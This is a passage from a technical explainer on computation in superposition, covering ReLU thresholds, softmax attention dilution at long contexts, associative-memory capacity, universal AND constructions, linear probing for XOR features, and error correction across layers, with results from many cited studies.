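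The detection score is the probability that an input with B gets a higher B output than an input without it, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 100 networks, the score was 0.505 after suppression. Restoring only B's bias to its value before suppression raised the score to 0.815. With a threshold that gave about 1 percent false positives, the restored readout detected 35.5 percent of inputs with B.

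Interference accounts for part of the shortfall. The score was 0.946 when the test compared inputs containing only B with inputs containing only A. It fell to 0.840 when the other 14 features could also be active, both with and without B. No readout of these activations can avoid every error. An input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same activations as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, because the activations encode only the difference between the two values.

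Restoring the bias works because it shifts all the readings equally and so preserves their order. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value also turned the suppressed readings into positive outputs, but it lowered the score to 0.159. With a strongly negative bias, A pushes B's reading further below zero than B's absence does, so the absolute value gave inputs with A the largest outputs.

The recovery depended on an unchanged hidden state, which the experiment ensured by fixing the feature directions. When Samanta and colleagues let the directions train at the same rate as the readout, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave a score of only 0.501. Training on only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B's own, had nearly the same effect. B disturbed those outputs without helping to predict them, so training reduced the interference by shrinking B's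 direction. A more flexible decoder could still detect B with a score of about 0.72, but a small amount of added noise reduced the score to chance.

These results show that a threshold and a weakened direction can both produce zero output, and that restoring the bias undoes only the threshold. They do not show how often language models suppress features this way, because these networks are tiny and the experimenters knew their features in advance.

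### Why the worst case hardly improves

A ReLU raises R² from 0.5 to 0.99 in the two-feature example, but even with a ReLU, the width a layer needs still grows almost as k² if its readouts must detect features correctly in every combination of k active features. Garg and colleagues prove this for k below √m.

A bias and a ReLU cannot reverse the order of two readings. The bias adds the same amount to every reading, and the ReLU never maps a smaller reading above a larger one. So if a neuron is positive on every input with the feature and zero on every input without it, the dot product r·h must already have been higher on every input with the feature. A linear readout with a suitable cut-off would have separated the two groups too. If the layer is too narrow, some feature can read higher on an input where it is absent than on one where it is present, and no bias corrects both cases.

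The two-feature example is consistent with this because R² is an average. At p = 0.01, both features are present with a probability of only 0.0001, so that input hardly affects the average, but it is enough to break a guarantee that covers every pair. For inputs with at most one active feature, the ReLU readout is perfect. A linear readout with a cut-off at 0.5 also detects the features perfectly on these inputs, but the ReLU has the advantage of recovering their correct values, 0 and 1.

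The example also concerns a fixed number of features, whereas the theorem describes how the width grows with k. Storing two features in one dimension rather than two cuts the width in half. Even if a layer could halve the width for any number of features, the required width would still grow almost as fast as k². The ReLU's advantage in average error has no such limit, because its unexplained variance approaches zero as the two features become rarer.

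The same theorem covers the step made from two ReLUs, since it is also a nondecreasing function of a single reading. The theorem does not cover the inhibition in the absolute-value network, because that inhibition combines the outputs of several neurons that read the activations in different directions, which can change the order of the readings. Garg and colleagues leave such two-layer readouts as an open question.

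## How attention heads select and read features

A neuron reads features at only one position, so a transformer needs an attention head to use a feature carried by another token. The head makes two linear readings of overlapping features, one to score positions and one to copy from them, and both pick up interference. The softmax between the two readings suppresses low-scoring positions, but it doesn't filter out unwanted features at the positions it selects.

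### Two readings in one head

To compute the scores, the head multiplies the current token's stream h by one matrix to get a query vector, and the stream hₜ at each position t by another matrix to get a key vector. Both vectors have far fewer dimensions than the stream, for example 128 compared with 4,096. The score of position t is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by the square root of their dimension.

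Both projections are linear, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains. If feature i has value fᵢ in the current token and feature j has value gⱼ at position t, the pair contributes fᵢgⱼAᵢⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ depends only on the head's weights. Biases add further terms. Any term that involves only the current token adds the same constant to the score at every position, which leaves the softmax unchanged.

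If the current token and the token at position t each have k active features, there are k² pairs of features that can contribute to the attention score, or 400 when k is 20. Suppose the head mapped every feature to a random unit vector in 128 dimensions. A typical mismatched pair would contribute about 0.09, and 400 of them with random signs would add up to about 1.8, which is more than the 1 contributed by a matching pair. A useful head therefore has to ignore most features. The simplest selective head has scores proportional to (a·h)(b·hₜ), where a reads one feature of the current token and b reads one feature at position t. Each reading has the usual noise of about √(k/d), or 0.07 for 20 active features in 4,096 dimensions.

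The value-output map copies information by projecting each hₜ down to 128 dimensions and back up to the width of the stream, and the head then averages the results. A later layer that reads a feature from this output in effect applies a linear readout to the streams at the attended positions, so it also picks up interference from other features there. The narrow projection can make this interference worse. If the map projected all features at random into 128 dimensions, the noise on a reading with 20 active features would be about 0.4 instead of 0.07. The map can avoid this only by reading a limited set of directions and dropping the rest.

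### Softmax as a soft threshold

Suppose one target position scores higher than 999 equal distractors by a gap Δ. Its weight is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + 999).

For a weight of 90 percent, e^Δ must be 9 × 999 = 8,991, so the gap Δ is about 9.1. The weight is 10 percent at a gap of 4.7 and 50 percent at a gap of ln 999, about 6.9. Softmax thus behaves like a threshold with a gradual slope, but this threshold depends on all the other scores, whereas a ReLU's is a fixed bias. Softmax also never outputs an exact zero. Its weights sum to one even if no position has the feature, in which case the head copies a mixture of irrelevant values.

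Noise in the distractors' scores raises the required gap, because the exponential magnifies upward errors more than it shrinks downward ones. A distractor whose score is 1 too high counts 2.72 times as much, and one whose score is 1 too low counts 0.37 times as much, which averages to 1.54. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ the average factor is e^(σ²/2), so the required gap becomes

Δ = ln(9 × 999) + σ²/2,

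which is 9.6 for σ = 1 and 11.1 for σ = 2. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) uses the same correction and gives its limit: σ must stay below √(2 ln n) for n distractors, or about 3.7 here. Beyond that, a few distractors with unusually high scores make up most of the denominator, and the average no longer describes a typical input.

In the selective head above, σ comes from feature interference. A position without the feature has a reading of about 0 ± √(k/d). Scaling the scores so that the target reaches Δ also scales this noise, to Δ√(k/d). With 20 active features, σ is about 0.65 and a gap of 9.3 is enough, but with 100, σ rises to about 1.6 and the gap has to be about 10.5.

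The target's own score is also noisy, and this noise does not average out because there is only one target. With 100 active features, a target whose score falls one standard deviation below its mean gets a weight of about 64 percent instead of 90 percent. Larger weights in the query and key matrices can reduce such errors only up to a point, because they scale signal and noise together and leave the order of the positions unchanged. For the target to outscore every distractor, the largest of n noisy readings has to stay below 1, which requires the number of active features k to be well below d/(2 ln n). This bound is about 300 for a thousand positions and 150 for a million.

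### Longer contexts

Each tenfold increase in the number of distractors adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the required gap. If the gap stays at the value needed for 999 distractors, the target's share of attention soon falls as more are added.

| Equal distractors | Gap needed for 90% | Target's weight at a gap of 9.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 9.1 | 90% |
| 9,999 | 11.4 | 47% |
| 99,999 | 13.7 | 8% |
| 999,999 | 16.0 | 0.9% |

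Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this happens to any softmax head whose scores stay within fixed bounds. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no position among n can have a weight above e^δ/n. They also prove that such bounds exist in transformers with a finite vocabulary. The input length at which this matters depends on δ, which they measured in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average δ was 5.7 across the heads of the 2B model and 5.8 across those of the 7B model. With a spread of 5.7, a single token among 4,000 could get at most about 7 percent of the weight. The largest spread in the 2B model was 14.8, enough for 99.8 percent, so a few heads could have singled out one token on that input, though most could not.

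One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the context length, n. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a model in which each token has score 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, all multiplied by γ ln n. If γ is below 1/(1−ρ), the weights even out to about 1/n. If γ is above it, each token attends only to itself, because the gap between its score with itself and its score with any other token, γ(1−ρ) ln n, exceeds ln n. When some tokens are more alike than others, there is an intermediate range in which a token attends to a small group of similar ones. The Qwen language models and a method called SSMax use logarithmic scaling of this kind. For purely random Gaussian scores, a smaller factor, of order √(ln n), is enough to concentrate the weight on a few positions, but these are the positions with the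 largest noise.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured this dilution directly. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on contexts of 256 documents to name the one that answers a query, then tested it on up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. They split the attention output of layer 19 into the part from the correct document and the part from all the others.

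| Documents | Size of the output from the correct document, relative to the total | Size of the whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 45 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 30 |

The layer's output stayed at a similar strength but came from the wrong documents. Accuracy on web-search questions fell from 95.8 percent with 500 documents to 0.2 percent with 10,000. The accuracy of Gemini-3-flash, which was not trained for the task, fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent.

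Besides diluting attention, adding documents made heads in layer 19 less likely to score the correct one highest. With 500 documents, at least one head in that layer did so on 98 percent of queries. This fell to 33 percent with 5,000 documents and 8 percent with 10,000. Scaling the scores cannot correct a wrong order within a head, although a different order in one layer can change what later layers read. Consistent with this, the fixes helped only partly. SSMax raised the correct document's share of attention at 10,000 documents from 0.0018 to 0.019. Combined with a step that let later layers attend to only the 256 most promising documents, it raised accuracy to about 20 percent, similar to a conventional retriever built from the same base model. A learned constant in the softmax denominator, which lets a head write little when nothing matches, raised accuracy to only 2.5 percent.

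Another option is to replace softmax with a function that can output exact zeros, such as *α-entmax*, which *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies. α-entmax gives a single target all the weight once its score exceeds those of equally scored distractors by 1/(α−1), however many distractors there are. At α = 1.5, the required gap is 2. Like a ReLU with a negative bias, α-entmax sets inputs below a threshold to zero.

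### What averaging removes

When several positions carry the same feature, the head can spread its weight over them. If it gives p positions equal weight and each copied value has independent noise of size s, the average has noise of size s/√p. With 25 positions, noise of 0.1 falls to 0.02.

Interference is often not independent, however: 25 copies of a token in similar surroundings have much the same active features, so they may carry almost identical errors. If "the text is in French" is active at every position and overlaps with the readout vector, its contribution to the average is as large as its contribution to any one position. When the errors at any two positions have correlation c, the noise in the average is

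s√(c + (1−c)/p).

If interference has a correlation of c = 0.2 between positions, averaging over 25 positions reduces its typical size from 0.1 to only 0.048, and averaging over more positions cannot bring it below 0.045. The difference between independent and shared noise also matters in the earlier example, where 10 percent of the attention weight goes to 999 distractors. Independent noise of size 1 in their values adds only about 0.003 to the output, but a component that all 999 values share reaches the output at a tenth of its full strength.

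The more strongly an attention head favors some positions over others, the less it averages out noise. If the noise is independent across positions, its variance is multiplied by the sum of the squared attention weights. For Gaussian attention scores with standard deviation σ over n positions, this sum is about e^(σ²)/n when σ is small. Averaging over 1,000 positions then reduces noise only as much as averaging equally over about 370 positions when σ is 1, or about 105 when σ is 1.5.

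*Gaussian Self-Attention at Long Contexts* (Yang, 2026) shows that noise can also survive a second round of averaging. Suppose ten tokens each attend to one position and a later step averages their ten outputs. If they attend to ten different positions, the errors are independent and partly cancel, but if they all attend to the same position, its error remains in full. For independent values, the remaining variance is proportional to the chance that two randomly chosen tokens attend to the same position.

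Yang works this out for tokens with random Gaussian features. If a head compares tokens along a single direction and attends very sharply, every token selects one of the two most extreme positions. Half the variance then remains, however long the context is, if all tokens can attend to the whole context, and a quarter remains if each token can attend only to earlier positions, as in language models. If the head compares tokens along r comparably strong directions, the remaining variance shrinks, but only in proportion to (ln n)^(−(r−1)/2). Real tokens are not Gaussian, but any group of tokens that attends to the same source will get the same error.

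### Weight matrices as associative memories

A head's matrices can do more than copy. They can store a table that maps each of many inputs to its own output. In Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, each input has a random unit vector e, each output has a random unit vector u, and the matrix is a sum of outer products,

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … ,

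with one term for each stored pair. Multiplying W by an input vector v gives each output vector uₚ a coefficient of eₚ·v, which is 1 for the matching input and close to zero for the others. The readout rule is to take the dot product of the result with every output vector and choose the largest.

The reading for the correct output is about 1. Every other stored pair adds the product of two small overlaps, one between inputs and one between outputs. Each overlap is about 1/√d, so the product is about 1/d. These products have random signs, so with P pairs the noise is about √P/d. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise reaches 0.1 at about 168,000 pairs. The largest of 168,000 wrong readings is then typically about 0.45, so the correct output still has the highest reading. Perpendicular vectors would allow only 4,096 pairs. Nichani and colleagues prove that a d-by-d matrix can store on the order of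 d² pairs, up to logarithmic factors, and that a matrix of rank r can store about r·d. A head with 128 dimensions can store about 5,200 pairs at the same noise level of 0.1.

This capacity is so high because choosing the largest reading tolerates a lot of interference. It also depends on having one input active at a time and a different output for each input. With k inputs active at once, the noise grows by a factor of √k, so the number of pairs at a given noise level falls by a factor of k. If many inputs share an output, their errors all point along the same output vector, so small overlaps between output vectors no longer reduce the noise, and capacity can fall to about d.

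Nichani and colleagues combine such memories in a one-layer transformer that answers questions like "capital of France" when "France" and "capital" are hidden among irrelevant tokens. The query-key matrix stores the sum of the relevant tokens' directions, so the final token attends to them and ignores the rest. With 40 relevant tokens in 4,096 dimensions, an irrelevant token gets a reading of about 0.1 instead of 0. The value-output map then turns "France" into the sum of all answers about France, and "capital" into the sum of all capitals. Paris is in both sums, so it gets a reading of 2, while Rome and the French president each get 1.

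In this construction, the number of attention parameters needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, and an information-theoretic lower bound shows that no design could do much better. The small transformers that Nichani and colleagues trained also stored facts in proportion to their parameter count, with at least 99 percent accuracy, and could trade attention parameters for MLP parameters. These results agree with the theory but don't establish that training found the same matrices. Nichani and colleagues did not determine how much large models use such memories.

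### Decoding over several layers

A transformer with several layers can do more than take one linear reading and apply a threshold. ISTA, a standard algorithm for recovering sparse vectors, starts from an estimate of the feature values, computes the part of the input that the estimate doesn't explain, uses this remainder to correct the estimate, and sets small values to zero. It repeats these steps until the estimate settles. A variant called LISTA runs a fixed number of rounds with learned parameters. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) proves that transformers can run LISTA-type algorithms on sparse recovery problems given in their context.

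Vompa infers from this that language models could pack features more densely than a linear readout can separate. The theorem makes that possible in principle, but it concerns solving a problem given in the prompt, not decoding the model's own residual stream. A direct version of ISTA would need an estimate for every feature in each round, and one MLP layer has far too few neurons for that. A model could still run a few rounds on a small group of features.

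### Feature pairs in trained heads

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for interference in attention heads whose features they knew. They trained single heads to find the one item among 16 that matched a query on two hidden variables, and to report that item's label. When the variables together had no more components than the head had dimensions, each component of the query interacted almost only with the same component of the key. With more components than dimensions, different components also interacted, as superposition predicts.

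Heads matching lists of binary values still reached 99 percent accuracy. With continuous values and only eight dimensions, accuracy was about 85 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that softmax makes the overlap tolerable because it gives most of the weight to the highest score. This is plausible, since a mismatched item only has to score clearly lower than the matching one, but they did not test it by replacing the softmax.

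In language models, researchers must first estimate the features. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) splits the attention scores of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, into contributions from pairs of features found by sparse autoencoders. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends at "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a "Mary" feature at the current token strongly matched a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles strongly matched itself. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-and-uncle feature, were weak.

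Interventions support this kind of account. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", suppressing the aunt-and-uncle feature on the key side in 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads stopped the model from repeating "Sally", and it named generic aunts instead. The feature matters to the selection, though having to change so many heads suggests that several of them do the same job.

Total interference can be large even when the cross terms between two prominent features are weak. Kamath and colleagues list the contributions by size, which can obscure the combined effect of many small ones. If 400 pairs each contribute 2 percent as much as the leading pair, with random signs, they add up to about 40 percent of it. The decomposition also leaves an error term for whatever the autoencoders miss, which could contain interference or features they did not find. And it explains the score of one position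 at a time, while the softmax depends on how that score compares with all the others.

The evidence that attention heads filter out interference is thinner than the evidence for MLPs. In small trained ReLU networks, negative biases and inhibiting weights cancel interference from known features. For heads, the capacity theorems and the measurements of dilution are solid, but none of these studies measures how much of the score noise in a language model comes from overlapping features, or whether training adjusts the score gap to overcome that noise. Heads are also harder to study because each one has high rank, combines two circuits and acts across a whole context, according to the post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that introduces HeadVis, a visualization tool. A feature may be spread across heads. The multitoken transcoders described in another post on the Thread give each feature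 its own weighted combination of several heads' attention patterns. Interference that looks large in one head could therefore cancel against interference in another, and measuring heads one at a time would miss this.

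## Computing new features from overlapping inputs

Thresholds and attention heads recover values that an earlier layer stored, but a network also has to compute new features, such as "the text is in French and about cooking". The simplest example is the AND of two features x₁ and x₂, each either present (1) or absent (0). The AND is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.

A linear readout can only approximate AND. The best one, (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4, gives −0.25 when neither feature is present, 0.25 when one is and 0.75 when both are, so it is always off by 0.25. A cut-off at 0.5 sorts these cases correctly, so AND is linearly separable before the layer computes anything. XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is present, is not linearly separable, and no linear readout improves on always outputting 0.5.

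A single neuron can compute the AND of two binary features exactly, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If the layer reads each feature with an error of at most ε, the output is wrong by at most 2ε. But m features have m(m−1)/2 pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features and about 5 × 10¹¹ for a million. Almost all of these neurons would be idle on any one input. For example, when three features are active, only three pairs have an AND of 1.

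### Sharing neurons between pairs

Hänni and colleagues use this idleness in a construction they call universal AND, which makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable from one layer. In the simplest version, each input has its own coordinate, so the inputs do not overlap. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and connects to each input with probability p and weight 1. If n of its inputs are active, the neuron outputs n − 1, or 0 if none are. It therefore responds when any two or more of its inputs are active. To read the AND of a particular pair, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both inputs.

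With 10,000 neurons, 1,000 inputs and p = 0.1, each neuron connects to about 100 inputs, which form about 4,950 pairs. Each pair of inputs shares about 10,000 × 0.1² = 100 neurons, and each triple shares about 10,000 × 0.1³ = 10. If x₁ and x₂ are the only active inputs, all their shared neurons output 1, and the reading is exactly 1. If a third input is also active, the 10 or so neurons connected to all three output 2, and the reading rises to about 1.1. If only x₁ and the third input are active, those 10 neurons output 1 and the other 90 output 0, so the reading is about 0.1 instead of 0.

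The table gives the expected reading for the pair when k inputs are active in total.

| Active inputs (k) | Both members active | One member active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

If the number of active inputs, k, is known, the readout for a pair is 0.9 higher when both members are active than when only one is. If k varies, a single cut-off separates the two cases only up to about ten active inputs. Beyond that, the readout for a pair with one active member can be higher than the readout for a pair whose two members are the only active inputs.

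These are averages over the random connections, and individual pairs differ. The number of neurons that a pair shares has a standard deviation of about 10, so it ranges from roughly 60 to 150 across all 499,500 pairs. The shift from a third input is usually between 0.07 and 0.13. But a few of the roughly 500 million ways to combine a pair with a third input shift the reading by 0.3 or more, and a guarantee for every input has to cover those cases.

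### What the averaging achieves

Each of the 100 neurons is an unreliable detector on its own. When a third input is active, a neuron has a 10 percent chance of being connected to it and giving an answer that is too high by 1. Its error therefore has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging over 100 neurons reduces the standard deviation to 0.03 because their connections are independent, so they make errors on different inputs. An attention head that averages similar tokens often doesn't reduce the error this much, because the tokens can carry the same interference.

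Averaging does not reduce the mean error of 0.1. Lowering p does, but it also leaves fewer neurons for each pair. With p = 0.01, the mean error falls to 0.01, but keeping 100 neurons per pair takes a million neurons, twice as many as giving each pair its own neuron. A pair shares dp² neurons, so keeping that number fixed makes p proportional to 1/√d. The total error from k active inputs is about kp, so limiting it to ε requires a width proportional to k²/ε².

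A different readout removes the shift without lowering p. It takes the average over neurons connected to both x₁ and x₂, subtracts the average over those connected only to x₁ and the average over those connected only to x₂, and adds the average over those connected to neither. If either input is absent, a connection to it doesn't affect a neuron's output, so the four averages cancel in expectation. If both are present, the expected reading is 0.9 to the power k − 2, which is 1 when nothing else is active but only 0.43 when k is 10. The noise also grows with k, so this readout too depends on sparsity.

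In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on the all-pairs task and found a readout of this kind, in which every neuron contributes to every output. Newgas estimates that its variance is of order k²/d, compared with k/(√d log² m) for the sparse connections of Hänni and colleagues. Denser connections make each neuron noisier, but the readout averages over far more neurons, so its variance is lower overall as long as k is small.

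### Widths in theory and at real sizes

The total number of inputs hardly matters in the 10,000-neuron example, because only active inputs cause errors. With a million inputs, a typical pair would still share about 100 neurons, and the pair sharing the fewest, out of 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, would share about 40. Hänni and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For a fixed k, if p = log² m/√d, a width of order log⁸ m/ε² is enough to read every pair to within ε on every k-sparse input. This width is polylogarithmic in m, meaning that it grows as a power of log m.

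That power is enormous at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With ε = 0.1, the formula taken literally gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as using one neuron for each pair of features. The theorem describes how the width grows as m becomes very large, and it doesn't specify the base of the logarithm or the constant in front. Natural logarithms would make the result 19 times smaller. The much smaller numbers in the worked example come from allowing larger errors and failures on some combinations of inputs.

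If the inputs overlap, a layer has to read the features and then add up the ones each neuron needs. Both steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can do them without an extra layer. Each neuron's input weights become the sum of the readout vectors of the features it is connected to. The interference also adds up. Suppose 100,000 features lie along random directions in 10,000 dimensions, and three are active. The interference on one reading is about 0.017. With p = 0.1, a neuron adds up 10,000 readings, and their combined interference is about 1.7, which is more than the difference of 1 that the neuron should respond to.

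For this case, the width in Hänni and colleagues' theorem is about √m/ε², again up to logarithmic factors. For a million features, √m is 1,000. The paper's abstract instead gives m^(2/3), or 10,000. The same m^(2/3) follows from requiring the combined interference at each neuron to stay small while every pair of features keeps some shared neurons. Both formulas are growth rates with unknown constants, so neither is an estimate for a real model.

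The same method works for larger combinations. A bias of −2 makes a neuron respond to three active inputs, and raising p to about 0.215 gives each triple 100 of the 10,000 neurons. A fourth active input then shifts the reading by about 0.2, twice the shift for pairs. Since sums and differences of ANDs can express any Boolean function of a few features, one layer can in principle make all such functions readable. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* extends the idea from logic gates to small networks packed into a larger one.

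### Untrained layers compute ANDs too

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Hänni and colleagues address this by proving that a layer needs no special design. They consider an untrained layer whose weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and whose biases are zero. For a fixed k, if the width is of order 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors, then with high probability the AND of every pair can be read to within ε.

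The readout adds a neuron's output if the weights connecting it to x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and subtracts it if the signs differ. If x₂ is absent, its weight has no effect on the neuron's output, but the sign of that weight still determines whether the readout adds or subtracts the output. Half of the outputs are therefore added and half subtracted, so they cancel on average. If both features are present, weights with matching signs reinforce each other, while weights with opposite signs partly cancel. For weights with standard deviation 1 and no other active input, the average output after the ReLU is about 0.80 when the signs match and 0.33 when they differ. The readout scales this difference up to 1.

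With 10,000 random neurons and two active inputs, the typical error is about 0.04, small enough to tell present pairs from absent ones across all 499,500 pairs. With 20 active inputs, the typical error is about 0.55, and many absent pairs would appear present. The error grows roughly in proportion to the number of active inputs because each additional one adds noise and makes the outputs depend less on the two features in a given pair.

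Hänni and colleagues extend the theorem to overlapping inputs of roughly equal length. A random neuron takes a single dot product with the activations instead of adding up thousands of separate readings, so its noise depends on k and barely on m. For a fixed k, the number of features can grow as any fixed power of the width, which is a weaker requirement on width than √m or m^(2/3). Newgas saw a related effect in experiments. Training only the readout, with the first layer frozen at random values, produced a similar pattern of readout weights. Training both layers improved the loss by only a constant factor.

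Someone who knows the weights can read the ANDs by building a separate readout for each pair, but a later layer has limited room for such readouts. An architecture also needs more neurons if it must be able to compute whichever list of m′ ANDs its parameters specify. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that such an architecture needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons when depth and precision are fixed.

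### Readable features that the network may not use

Researchers often look for a feature by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from a layer's activations. Many prefer linear probes, arguing that a more complex probe is more likely to pick up signals the model itself does not use, while a linear probe has to rely on what the activations already encode (*Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024).

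The random-layer theorem weakens that argument. A linear probe cannot compute XOR from x₁ and x₂, but the layer before it can supply the nonlinearity by accident. A linear readout can find each of an untrained layer's 499,500 ANDs along some direction, even though none of them serves a purpose. Hänni and colleagues conclude that successful probing is not strong evidence that a model uses a concept, even if the probe's direction explains, say, 80 percent of the variance. They give the same warning about the features that sparse autoencoders find.

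The warning has limits. The theorem constructs its readouts from known weights and, as Shi and colleagues note, does not guarantee that a probe trained on a finite number of examples would find them. Accidental features should also be harder to extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a way to measure this difficulty, developed by Voita and Titov in 2020, that scores a probe by both its final accuracy and the effort it needs, such as the amount of training data. Needing a lot of effort would suggest that the model does not represent the feature prominently. Showing that the model uses a feature still requires changing the feature and observing the downstream effects.

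### Probing for XOR in language models

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tried to refute a claim that language models linearly represent the XOR of features even when they have no obvious use for it. The experiments used LLaMA-2-13B and about 3,000 true and false statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Linear probes at layer 14 predicted the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which is true when exactly one of them is present, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. A probe that computes OR would reach only 75 percent, because OR and XOR agree in three of the four cases.

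The finding mattered because it seemed to imply that probes should fail on new kinds of data. If a probe for feature a is trained only on examples where feature b is absent, a and "a XOR b" always have the same value, so the probe learns a mixture of their directions. When b is present, "a XOR b" is the opposite of a, so that part of the mixture pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the parts cancel and accuracy drops to chance. In practice, probes often do better. In Marks's own data, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, though transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it was worse.

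A difference in strength could explain this. If the class means are half as far apart along the XOR direction as along the basic feature's direction, a probe along the difference of the means separates true from false by 1.25 on the training data and by only 0.75 when b is present, but still classifies every example correctly. Marks found some support for such a difference. "Not" and "Alice" lined up with the first and third largest directions of variation in the activations, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onward. Newgas reached a similar conclusion from the small trained networks. Reading XOR from those networks takes weights of up to 13.3 on the groups of neurons, compared with 4 for a single input, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will usually favour the basic feature.

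The reason the XORs are readable is less clear. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the random-layer effect explains it. Since XOR equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂), any layer that makes both features and their AND readable also makes their XOR readable. But an earlier control by Marks counts against the simplest version of this explanation. After Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe did no better than the 75 percent accuracy of predicting XOR with OR.

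The theorem and the control are compatible if the shuffled model violates the theorem's conditions. The theorem allows only a few features to be active at once, whereas a real token could carry many, and errors grow with the number of active features, k. A small experiment described in the comments on the post is consistent with this explanation. It used ten random layers and input vectors whose entries were all 1 or −1, so nothing was sparse. XORs were readable only when each input appeared in many copies, which strengthens its signal relative to the rest.

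Other explanations attribute the effect to training. Marks favored the explanation that a trained model computes many useful features, each slightly correlated with some Boolean function of a and b, and that a probe adds up these weak signals. Another commenter proposed that a and b share neurons and attention heads, which makes the representation of a slightly different when b is present. Any consistent difference of this kind is enough for a probe to read XOR. Both explanations predict that shuffling the weights would destroy the effect, and it did.

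The finding may depend on the model and the data. One commenter, using a different model and product reviews, got above 90 percent probe accuracy on the individual features but at most 75 percent on their XOR. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, XOR probes beat 75 percent only in the last layer at a single training checkpoint. Marks's main experiment had only about 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions, so a linear probe could fit any labels on them. All the evidence therefore comes from the roughly 600 held-out statements, which share the same templates. Hänni et al. and Newgas offer explanations but did not test them in a language model. None of these experiments checked whether the model uses the XORs.

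Such a check is possible when the task requires XOR. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained small transformers on a rule that sets each cell in a row to the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. In two models that had learned the rule, linear probes for the XOR were at chance after the first layer and reached 98.4 percent after the second. The models' own output maps, applied to the intermediate activations, gave the right answer at most 3 percent of the time before the second layer and always after it. Removing the second layer eliminated all of the models' accuracy. Removing a layer also deletes everything else it does, but together with the output map results, it is much better evidence that the models use the XOR than a probe alone.

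## Why noise grows across layers and how a layer can correct it

When a layer computes an AND, later layers usually use the result, including any error in it. A neuron that computes an AND can double the error in its inputs, so an error of 0.001 could grow to about 1 after ten layers. This is a worst case, since errors with random signs partly cancel, but superposition also adds new interference at every layer. A deep network that computes in superposition therefore has to reduce the noise in its intermediate layers.

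### What counts as error correction

Error correction takes a noisy d-dimensional encoding of m features and returns another d-dimensional encoding of the same features with less interference. Hänni and colleagues give an exact definition for features that are either present (1) or absent (0). Suppose at most k features are present and every reading of the input is within ε of its true value. A layer corrects errors if some fixed set of readout vectors then recovers every value from its output to within a smaller error ε′. The input can contain any other disturbance that keeps the readings within ε, so it doesn't have to be an exact sum of feature directions.

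A single thresholded reading cleans only one feature per neuron, but a correction layer has to clean all m features with roughly d neurons. Later layers must also be able to read the correction layer's output in the same way as its input.

The layer's output also packs m features into d dimensions, so it has its own interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the classical lower bound on overlaps also applies when readout vectors differ from feature directions. If each readout vector reads its own feature at full strength and m is much larger than d, the typical interference from one active feature is at least about 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Random directions come within 0.05 percent of the bound, measured by mean squared overlap. Correction can remove noise that has built up above this bound, but it can't reduce interference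 below it.

### Why separable features are not enough

The definition asks for readings close to the true values. Linear separability, which asks only for the right ranking, doesn't survive further computation.

Take again the square of activations (x, y) with coordinates from −1 to 1. One feature is present when x ≥ 0 and the other when y > 0. Each is separable, because its own coordinate ranks the inputs correctly. Now consider their AND at two points:

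- At (0, 0.5) both features are present, but at points just to the left the first is absent.
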